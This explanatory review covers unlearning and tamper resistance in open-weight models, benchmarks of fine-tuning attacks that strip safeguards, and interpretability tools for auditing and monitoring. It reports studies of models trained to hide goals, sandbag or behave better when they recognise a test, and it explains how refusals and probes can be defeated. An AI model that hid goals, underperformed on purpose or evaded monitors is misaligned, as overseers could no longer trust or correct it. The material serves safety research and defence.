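Unlearning is training meant to remove knowledge from a model. Developers can do it after seeing what a finished model can do, and it costs far less than pretraining again on filtered data. But if they publish the weights, anyone who downloads the model can train it further.

### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

To unlearn a subject, a developer collects a "forget set", such as papers on making viruses more infectious, and a "retain set" of material that the model should still handle well. One simple method changes the weights to lower this quantity:

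−(error on the forget set) + α × (error on the retain set)

Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. The number α sets how strongly training protects everything else. Another common method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text, much as circuit breaking does. *K-Bench* (2026) also covers methods that leave the weights unchanged and suppress the knowledge at runtime, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them.

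After unlearning, a model may do no better than chance on questions about the hazard. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, pointed out that this could mean two things. The training may have removed the information from the weights, or it may only have made the information harder to get at. They explained removal with the founding date of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Suppose the date had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the date, the weights afterwards should be the same in both cases, apart from random variation. In symbols:

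I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning and Y for the correct answer. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is zero when no analysis of the weights could help anyone guess the answer.

Nobody can try every way of studying the weights, so Deeb and Roger devised a practical test of whether unlearning removes facts from them. They had a model unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of various twentieth-century events, then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened can't teach a model the date of another, so any of the remaining facts it recovers must have been in the weights all along.

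Researchers tested three unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, at settings that reduced its accuracy on other subjects by at most 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached with the same retraining, when tested on knowledge from pretraining. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. For example, if the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, an unlearned model with 88% of that accuracy would score about 53%, and would keep about four-fifths of the original's advantage over chance. Even allowing for guesses, most of the knowledge was still in the models.

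*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) also concluded that unlearning mostly obscures hazardous knowledge, as refusal training does. The cause is probably similar, since training gives the same reward for disrupting the response with a small change as for erasing the knowledge behind it. The retain set makes the small change more likely, because it is difficult to erase dangerous virology without harming ordinary virology.

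Ordinary tests can easily miss this. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) notes that most of them measure a model immediately after unlearning, which gives little idea of how it will behave after someone attacks or modifies it. Deeb and Roger add that some tests use invented facts that the model was first taught by fine-tuning. Their results suggest that such tests make a method look more robust than it is on knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually need to remove.

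### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge, a developer can include fine-tuning attacks in training. This nests the attacker's problem inside the defender's. The attacker starts from the released weights and looks for changes that restore the dangerous ability. The defender looks for weights that work well for ordinary purposes and still perform poorly on dangerous tasks after the attack.

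Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, turned this into a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. It looks for the weights θ that minimise:

λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attacker ends up with after fine-tuning θ.
- E is the average over a collection of simulated attacks.
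- L_TR is the safety loss. It is low when the attacked model still does badly on D_TR, a set of hazardous text.
- L_retain is the retention loss. It is low when the model, before any attack, predicts the ordinary text in D_retain well and its activations on that text stay close to what they were before this training.
- λ_TR and λ_retain are numbers that set how much each goal counts.

Averaging over attacks is a weakness of TAR because a real attacker will pick whichever attack works best. Ideally, the defender would prepare for the worst possible attack, but nobody can list them all, so TAR trains against a sample.

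Tamirisa and colleagues began with a model that had already been through ordinary unlearning. Each training step then went roughly as follows:

1. Starting from the current weights, simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the way, measure the safety loss on hazardous text that the attacker isn't using, and calculate which changes to the weights would lower it.
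3. Calculate which changes to the original weights would lower the retention loss.
4. Combine the two sets of changes, using the λ values, and apply them to the original weights. Discard the attacked weights and start again.

The choice of safety loss made a large difference. When the loss was the attacker's own training error with the sign reversed, so that the defender gained from raising it, the error rose sharply for the first few steps and then quickly fell. Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over every possible next token, which eventually kept the attacker's error high for the whole simulated attack.

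The method takes a lot of compute because each step of the defender's training includes a whole simulated attack. The defender trained for 750 steps, each with a 64-step attack, so the attacks alone took 48,000 steps. An exact calculation would also have to trace how the result of each attack depended on the starting weights, which takes too much memory, so the researchers used an approximation. They still needed eight high-end chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. Shortening the simulated attacks to save compute weakens the defence, since resistance lasted longer when the training attacks were longer.

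### From self-destructing models to TAR

The idea of training against a future attacker is older than TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues trace it to Henderson and colleagues, who proposed "self-destructing models" in 2023 and used a similar two-level method to stop a small, older-style language model from learning a harmful task.

*Representation Noising* (2024) describes a method that needs less compute because it doesn't simulate attacks during training. It trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful material resemble random noise. Ordinary ability hardly changed. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 46% on a broad test of knowledge before the training and 45% afterwards. The paper also reports that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

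TAR's results looked even stronger. The table shows the revised biology figures, with attack results averaged over 26 variations of fine-tuning. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | General knowledge | Hazard questions before attack | Hazard questions after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR without simulated attacks | 59.7% | 27.3% | 61.6% |
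| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Before any attack, the three defended models looked equally safe. Afterwards, only the model trained against simulated attacks still scored close to chance. Its general knowledge score fell by 12.6 percentage points, and the average loss across biology, chemistry and cyberattack was 10.6 points. When Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals instead of unlearning, the gain was small. Harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

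### Outside tests of the new defences

Tamirisa and colleagues first claimed that TAR could withstand up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) used the developers' own code to rerun some of the original tests of TAR and representation noising. They shuffled the attacker's training examples and ran each attack five times. They tested TAR against three attacks, two of which had originally failed completely. The attacker's best run of each brought accuracy on the hazard questions above 60%, close to the undefended model's. Representation noising also failed in the attacker's best runs at two of the three settings they tried.

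The best run matters because an attacker can keep trying. If an attack worked only one time in five, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Averaging over many attacks hides this and can make testing look broader than it was. The original paper counted 28 attackers for biology, but 20 of them used the same approach on the same dataset with different settings.

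Qi and colleagues also found that the first version of TAR had kept more knowledge than its score implied. It did no better than chance on the standard multiple-choice test, but got more than 45% right when they put the same questions in a chat format and read the whole reply. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Both TAR and representation noising lost much of their effect after training on unrelated material. That material couldn't have retaught the models the missing knowledge, so here too the defences had largely hidden it rather than removing it.

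Tamirisa and colleagues have since corrected the paper, after finding hazardous text in the data meant to preserve ordinary ability and a software bug that had made their tests too similar to the training. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps. In most of their tests, the defence holds steadily for 500 steps and becomes unreliable by 1,000.

Qi and colleagues recommend narrower claims, and compare them to the ratings of safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A model's defence could have a similar rating, but buyers of safes can also rely on guards and alarms to cut an attack short, while nobody is there to interrupt a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home.

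Kuo, Smith and Yadav showed in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that simple, well-known attacks often get past recent defences, including TAR and SEAM, a newer self-destructing method.

### TamperBench

Developers of defences had been choosing their own attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng et al., 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against the same nine kinds of tampering. Six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, two were fine-tuning on harmless data, and one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with published defences.

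The main measure, StrongREJECT, scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the reply is. To check that the tampered models were still capable, the researchers also gave them 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each model and kind of tampering, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. Without that limit, the results can be misleading. Qwen3-8B became very compliant under one attack, but its MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would have been a poor assistant for any purpose.

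Every model failed, and even the most resistant had a worst score above 0.74. The worst scores of the ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging kind of tampering was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak. It averaged 0.84 across the models. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 to 0.82, depending on how much of the model it changed, and the other harmful variants averaged 0.76 to 0.79. Altering internal activity had a milder effect on the larger models. Smaller trials suggested that size does not protect a model. The same attack brought a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93 and the 8-billion version to 0.83.

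Of the five published defences, TAR did best, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, versus 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's ability and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, but gave almost no protection against malicious attacks.

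Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models. Again, none withstood the full set of attacks. They had more success against a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data. After they tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a large, carelessly assembled dataset might accidentally do about as much damage as the weakened attack.

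The study covered only safeguards that make a model refuse, though the benchmark can also test models that never learned the hazardous material, such as those trained on filtered data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats careful selection of training data as the state of the art for open-weight models, and says that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstands only several hundred steps when outsiders test it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts the figure at dozens of steps.

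### Limits on slowing an attacker

Estimates like these differ partly because the number of steps depends on how the attacker trains. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked earlier defences at five learning rates, which set how much each step changes the weights. At the lowest rate, TAR withstood all 510 steps of the test. At the highest, the model scored above 60% on the hazard questions after about 66 steps. The filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* lasted about 126 steps at that rate, but the comparison is rough because the two base models differ.

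Rosati and colleagues also looked for a defence that could guarantee slow training. In the simplest case, where the attacker's error is shaped like a smooth bowl, the best standard training method needs roughly this many steps:

steps ≈ d × √(2L / ε)

Here *d* is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, *L* measures how sharply the error curves, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. A defender can't do much about *d*, because pretraining usually leaves a model close to the weights that a new task needs, so the defender has to increase *L* instead. Making *L* 100 times larger multiplies the number of steps by 10. Sharper curvature also forces the attacker to take smaller steps, which can become too small to have any effect.

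SpecDef is a defence that rewrites a model's weights so that the model gives the same answers but becomes extremely hard to train. At its stronger settings, it stopped every standard fine-tuning attack tested, on models of up to 20 billion parameters. It also stops harmless fine-tuning, so a hospital couldn't adapt the model to its own records.

The researchers then proved that their defence has a limit, which it shares with a broad class of methods that slow training. An attacker who understands the defence can restore normal speed using extra resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. In a test on a small model, making the defence 100 times stronger raised the model size the attacker needed from about 4 to about 10 times that of the defended model. The researchers conclude that such methods can deter attackers with little skill or money but not a government that wants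 a weapon. They suggest looking for guarantees in computer security instead, such as special forms of encryption or hardware checks.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in October, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, that even truly removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. A model can meet Deeb and Roger's standard perfectly, with zero mutual information, and still learn the missing material very fast. The paper includes a simple mathematical example in which the model needs only one training step.

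They used the same reasoning to challenge the results for data filtering. Many different sets of weights give identical answers but train at different speeds. After 293 steps, the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* had reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered one. When the researchers rewrote the filtered model's weights in an equivalent form, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

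That claim goes further than the evidence. A model can raise its score on questions it trains on by memorising the answers. On questions it had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. This gap is about as large as the variation between runs, and each model had only three runs, so the experiment neither confirms the advantage of filtering nor rules it out. The theoretical result is more secure. Before claiming that a defence will last, a developer has to show both that the knowledge is gone and that the model learns slowly under an attacker's best training method.

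### A moving target

A defence built into open weights has to hold for years after release, while attackers' computing gets cheaper every year. The online essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* works out what this implies for biological weapons. It uses Epoch AI's estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given result about 4.2-fold each year, although algorithmic progress comes in jumps and may not continue at that pace.

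For a defence to stay beyond an attacker's budget for *t* years while costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, it must satisfy:

cost to break today ≥ budget × rᵗ

For a defence to hold for three years against an attacker with $10,000, breaking it must cost about $27,000 today if only hardware improves, or about $740,000 if algorithms improve as well. By the essay's estimate, the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, roughly 1/140 of the first figure and 1/3,700 of the second.

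Those models had only 7 billion parameters, and larger ones cost more to fine-tune. The essay supposes that the cost of breaking a defence rises as some power *k* of model size:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here *C₀* is the cost of attacking a model with *N₀* parameters, and *C* is the cost for one with *N*. If an attack costs $200 at 7 billion parameters and the cost rises in direct proportion to size (*k* = 1), attacking a 700-billion-parameter model would cost $20,000. For the cost to reach $740,000, *k* would have to be about 1.8. Such a steep rise is far from certain because, although each training step costs more on a larger model, larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. Cost did rise with size in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues attacked, but those models were much smaller.

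Even a perfect defence would have limited value, because an attacker has no reason to break it once training a comparable model from scratch is cheaper. The essay puts the original training cost of the biological model Evo 2 at about $10 million. That cost would fall below $100,000 within four years at the faster rate of decline, but would take more than a decade to do so at the slower rate.

Skill is also becoming less of an obstacle. Fine-tuning a large model used to require an engineer, but AI agents can now do more of that work. The need for data may remain a bigger obstacle, as O'Brien and colleagues argued in the case of filtering. The dollar estimates don't account for it.

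### What a higher price can buy

All this makes permanent protection unlikely, but a defence can be useful for a while. If it multiplies the attacker's cost by *m*, it delays the day when a given budget is enough by:

years gained = ln(m) / ln(r)

A tenfold higher cost gives a delay of about 1.6 years at the faster rate of decline and 6.8 years at the slower one. Even the shorter delay is longer than the few months by which leading open models trail closed ones, and defenders could use it to fix software or improve screening for dangerous biological orders. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, similarly describe tamper resistance as a supplement to other defences, and one that attackers will eventually get around.

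Making tampering more expensive also reduces the number of people who can afford it, though how much this helps depends on the crime. Another $10,000 for computing might deter a small-time fraudster, but probably not someone who can afford to make and spread a pathogen. Because people can share altered models, however, the price has to be high enough to deter whoever is most willing to pay it.

The delay can also end early if another developer releases an equally capable model without the defence. Developers currently have good reason to leave it out, because TAR's loss of general knowledge would make their product worse than their competitors'. For a company that keeps its weights closed, the defence would mainly help after a theft, while every paying customer would get the weaker model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s conclusion that tamper-resistant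 fine-tuning is promising but has so far been hard to make robust. Until that changes, a developer deciding whether to publish weights has to assume that a capable attacker can undo the training, and should include such an attempt in its worst-case tests.

There is better evidence that these methods can keep people from removing a safeguard by accident. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology-restricted model on economics texts, its economics accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its score on the hazard questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. A bank could therefore adapt such a model without restoring much of what the developer had suppressed. It would still have to keep hazardous biology out of its training data, because fine-tuning on it can damage a TAR model's general ability.

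## Interpretability

Unlearning can stop a model from stating facts that are still in its weights, so testers have reason to examine the model's internals as well as its answers. Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal activity produces its behaviour. Its methods work on any model whose activations a researcher can record, but whether they stay useful no matter who holds the weights depends on what they are used for. Researchers can use them to learn how models work in general, auditors to check a particular model before release, and hosts to detect problems in a model that is already running.

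### Reading and changing activations

The simplest tool is the linear probe, which some hosts already run on live traffic. A researcher can train one on the activations from a few hundred labelled prompts. An even simpler version subtracts one average from another:

direction = (average activation on harmful prompts) − (average activation on harmless prompts)

The further a new prompt's activation lies along this direction, the more it resembles the activations from the harmful examples, so a probe can detect only what its builder labeled.

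A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them:

activation ≈ c₁ × feature₁ + c₂ × feature₂ + …

For any one activation, nearly all the *c* values are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature might respond to chocolate in recipes. The dictionary can miss concepts that rarely come up in its training text.

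At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the dictionary with ordinary sentences. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces this error:

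error = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here *h* is the activation, V(h) is the description and *R* is the copy that rebuilds the activation. A description that leaves out something important gives a worse reconstruction. The descriptions are easy to read but often wrong in detail. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentioned. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several neighbouring tokens and check them by other means.

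Steering changes activations instead of reading them. While the model runs, the researcher adds a chosen direction *v*, multiplied by a strength α:

new activation = h + α × v

If steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour as predicted, the direction probably plays a part in causing that behaviour. A probe alone can't establish this, because it may pick up information that the model doesn't use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it was already planning to rhyme this with "rabbit". They edited the description to be about a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. About half the time, the new line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became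 the most common endings.

### Findings that carry over to other models

Nobody can withdraw knowledge of how models work once it is published, so it remains available whether frontier weights are open or closed. Open weights also let more people produce this knowledge. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, give the example of Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for one of Google's open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes one such study, which trained probes inside R1 and OpenAI's open gpt-oss.

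But a finding about one model is of limited use if it doesn't hold for others. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this with 11 open models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran the same prompts through two models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then used the map to carry over a direction found in the first model. For refusals, they added the carried direction to the second model's activations and counted how often it began refusing harmless requests. They compared this with the effect of the second model's own refusal direction:

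recovery = (effect of carried direction − effect of none) / (effect of own direction − effect of none)

They did the same with a direction that picks out correct answers to multiple-choice questions. The results depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map.

| Direction carried over | Map fitted on ordinary questions | Map also fitted on prompts like those the tool handles |
|---|---|---|
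| Refusal | 54% | 102% |
| Correct answers, science questions | 16% | 88% |
| Correct answers, common misconceptions | 77% | 98% |

The extra prompts needed no labels, and 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for refusals. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Model size made little difference, since a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked fully on a 70-billion-parameter one. A map fitted only on mathematics problems transferred almost nothing, which may explain why earlier attempts to move directions between models often failed.

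This is good evidence that different models represent some concepts in similar ways, at least up to 72 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is almost 40 times larger than that. The method also needs activations from both models, so a company could use it to transfer an outsider's discovery to its closed model, but the outsider couldn't.

### What open models reveal about closed ones

Outsiders can't see a closed model's activations, so they have to compare models by their behaviour. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini model, on 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions. The study measured how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no", and how much that preference changed when sentences were deleted from the prompt one at a time. The size of the change indicates how much the model had relied on the deleted sentence.

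For a typical pair of one open and one closed model, one model's preferences explained about 67% of the variation in the other's. The effects of deleting sentences on one model explained only 40% of the variation in the effects on the other. The models often gave the same answer while relying on different parts of the text, so an explanation of the open model's answer could be wrong for the closed one. Pairs of open models agreed no better (65% and 40%), so the mismatch seems to occur between models in general, not specifically between open and closed ones.

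The choice of internal measurement matters too. Attention patterns (how much weight a model gives to each part of the prompt) matched closely among the open models, with a median agreement of about 90%, but they explained less than 1% of the effects of deleting sentences. An outsider who relied on attention would therefore find close agreement on a measure that hardly predicts what the models do.

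*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) measured the similarity between different models' activations on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.875 in the layers that process the input and 0.274 in the later layers, where more of the reasoning happens. This suggests that findings about how models recall facts should transfer better than findings about how they reason. Some findings from later layers can still transfer, since Armstrong and colleagues carried their correct-answer direction between layers three-quarters of the way through the models. Two models may differ greatly overall and still have a few corresponding directions.

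A finding from an open model is best treated as a hypothesis about a closed one. Someone with access to the closed model can test that hypothesis with little effort.

### Auditing a model before release

In March 2025, Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a goal that a model had learned to hide. It trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Three teams that received the model and samples of its training data uncovered the goal, while a fourth that could only send it prompts failed, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The successful teams could search the training data as well as the activations, so the result is clearer evidence that deep access helps auditors than that interpretability does.

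Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave a similar model to AI agents that could question it and read text descriptions of its activations but not search its training data. Some of the agents still found the model's hidden goal. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help the agents.

The researchers also used the descriptions in their pre-release audit of Opus 4.6. They wanted to know whether the model recognised safety tests as tests, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse afterwards. They read descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and marked the transcript if any description mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, they marked more than 5% of the transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model had never written that it suspected a test. For comparison, they marked 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing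 tests.

Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic never raised it. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure showed less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, so a low reading is only weak evidence that the model didn't suspect a test.

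Steering can reveal misbehaviour that a model doesn't show when it recognises a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of cases in one evaluation, and in 8% after researchers subtracted the activation direction for recognising a test. Some of the increase could be a side effect of disturbing the model, but an auditor who saw only the 0% result would have had no reason to look further.

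Interpretability tools did less well in other tests. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave 56 models one hidden behaviour each, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which got the model to continue many varied pieces of raw text, raised this to 58.0%. On one of the easier types of model, tools that read or changed activations raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On harder types this gain disappeared, and tools that had helped before often made the agent do worse. The comparison, from February 2026, doesn't include the newer text descriptions. The best tool doesn't read activations, but it requires control over the format of the model's input, which a customer of a closed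 model may not have.

An audit is harder still when someone has prepared the model to defeat it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues at AISI, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, some of them to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of ability, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. The second team classified one of the five correctly, and two after it was allowed to train the models. Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged harmless ones, because the first team had trained the harmless models to have odd habits, such as using double negatives. Five models are too few to show much about how often audits fail, but the result is a reason to be cautious about trusting an audit that finds nothing wrong.

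Developers of open and closed models can both run these audits, but open developers gain more from auditing before release because they can't recall the weights. If a developer trains away a flaw found in an audit, every copy of the corrected weights includes the fix, even a stolen one. The audit is less informative about a copy that someone has since fine-tuned, and the copy's new owner would have to repeat the work.

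### Monitoring a model as it runs

Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. This makes it harder to supervise models by reading what they write, which *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards monitoring activations and other immediate safety work. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

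A probe that works on short test prompts can fail once deployed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers trained probes on short inputs and tested them on long ones containing requests for help with cyberattacks. Simple probes that averaged over the whole input missed 99% of these requests, because a few harmful lines barely changed the average. A redesigned probe that based its score on the most suspicious short stretch of text missed 3%.

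False alarms are a problem in long sessions too. The test set in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) has 6,282 records of AI agents at work, with about 19 passages to score in each. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless passage in a thousand, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt nearly 2% of harmless sessions of that length:

1 − 0.999¹⁹ ≈ 0.019

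For this reason the researchers set their alarm thresholds by whole sessions instead of single passages.

Fine-tuning changes the activations that a probe reads, so it might also break the probe. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four pretrained models to detect harmful requests. The training prompts included pairs with similar wording, such as questions about killing a Python process (a running program) and killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, unchanged, to two descendants of the same model: the developer's chat version and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning on 800,000 samples.

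The direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees in the descendants. In the reasoning models, that rotation alone would have reduced a probe's separation to 82% to 86% of its original value (the cosine of the angle), but the probes kept 88% to 98%. Their AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

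A hospital that fine-tunes an open model could therefore probably keep using a probe that came with it. It should still check the alarm threshold, because AUC measures only whether the probe ranks prompts in the right order. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, in a set they hadn't been trained on. That error rate would be too high for blocking requests, but it might be acceptable for triggering a more careful check.

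Neither kind of descendant model had been trained to evade the probe. Someone hostile who has the weights wouldn't need to train the model to evade it, because running the model without the probe is easier. Even if the probe still works well after fine-tuning, it protects people as a live monitor only where whoever serves the model chooses to run it.

### Help for attackers

Critics object that understanding a safeguard helps people remove it. The clearest example is research on the refusal direction, which explained how models refuse but also showed people with the weights how to stop them refusing, without any training. Armstrong and colleagues found that a refusal direction from one model can also work in another, which makes the problem somewhat worse.

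Supporters of the research reply that it exposed how shallow refusals already were. Attackers could remove refusals with a few dozen fine-tuning examples before anyone had explained the mechanism, and a developer might have released a dangerous model because they trusted its refusals. People building safeguards also use this knowledge, in methods such as circuit breaking and RMU.

The reply is convincing about whether attackers could remove refusals, but less convincing about the quality of the resulting models. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, the method based on activations preserved general knowledge that fine-tuning damaged, so interpretability gave attackers a more capable model. But removing refusals would have stayed easy anyway, and developers who know this can focus on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights.

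When a probe serves as a live monitor on a hosted model, customers can't alter the model's activations, but details of the probe might help them find wording that it misses. A company can publish its general method and keep the probe's coefficients private. This won't work for a probe released with open weights, because anyone can test attacks against it on their own hardware.

### What outsiders can do with a closed model

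*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send prompts and read the replies, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators record activations and fine-tune the model.

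Most outsiders get only black-box access. Even some grey-box information has become scarce, and Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their interfaces don't provide probabilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argued for white-box audits, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still described outsiders' access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without defining it. Time is also short, and AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

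Developers have some reason to be cautious about giving evaluators deep access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or learn how to get past the safeguards. Probabilities alone can reveal a model's approximate size. Charnock and colleagues favour structured access, in which evaluators run certain analyses through a controlled interface and never receive the weights. A developer could, for instance, run an outsider's probe on its model and return only the scores. Some of the more secure technical arrangements are still awkward to use. Secure enclaves, for example, which are protected areas of a computer, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

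*Position* (2025) proposes that frontier developers release small open relatives of their closed models, so that outsiders can find problems and fixes that carry over to the large ones. The proposal relies heavily on an experiment that Armstrong and colleagues say covered models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their own results make the proposal more plausible, though the developer would still have to confirm each finding on the large model.

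Researchers can at least practise on open models with known flaws. *AuditBench* provides 56 of them, and *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides an open copy of Anthropic's hidden-goal model for testing audit methods. Anthropic has also published its text-description tools for several popular open models, so outsiders can test the method behind the Opus 4.6 audit. Repeating the audit itself would require Opus 4.6's activations, which Anthropic's customers don't receive.

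## Worst-case testing and the decision to release

Even if an audit finds nothing alarming, the developer must still decide whether to publish the weights. A developer that plans to host the model can judge it mostly by how the finished product behaves, because customers will use it with its refusals and filters in place. After an open release, other people can change the model. Some will train away the refusals or add a search tool, and a few may train it further on the subject that worried the developer.

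Many developers of open models have estimated risk by measuring how often the published version refuses unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, object that a determined attacker won't use that version. Tse and colleagues likewise want developers to assess what someone with the weights and ample resources could get the model to do by fine-tuning it. They also think a published model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a hosted one, because its developer can't choose who uses it or watch what they do.

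### OpenAI's attack on its own model

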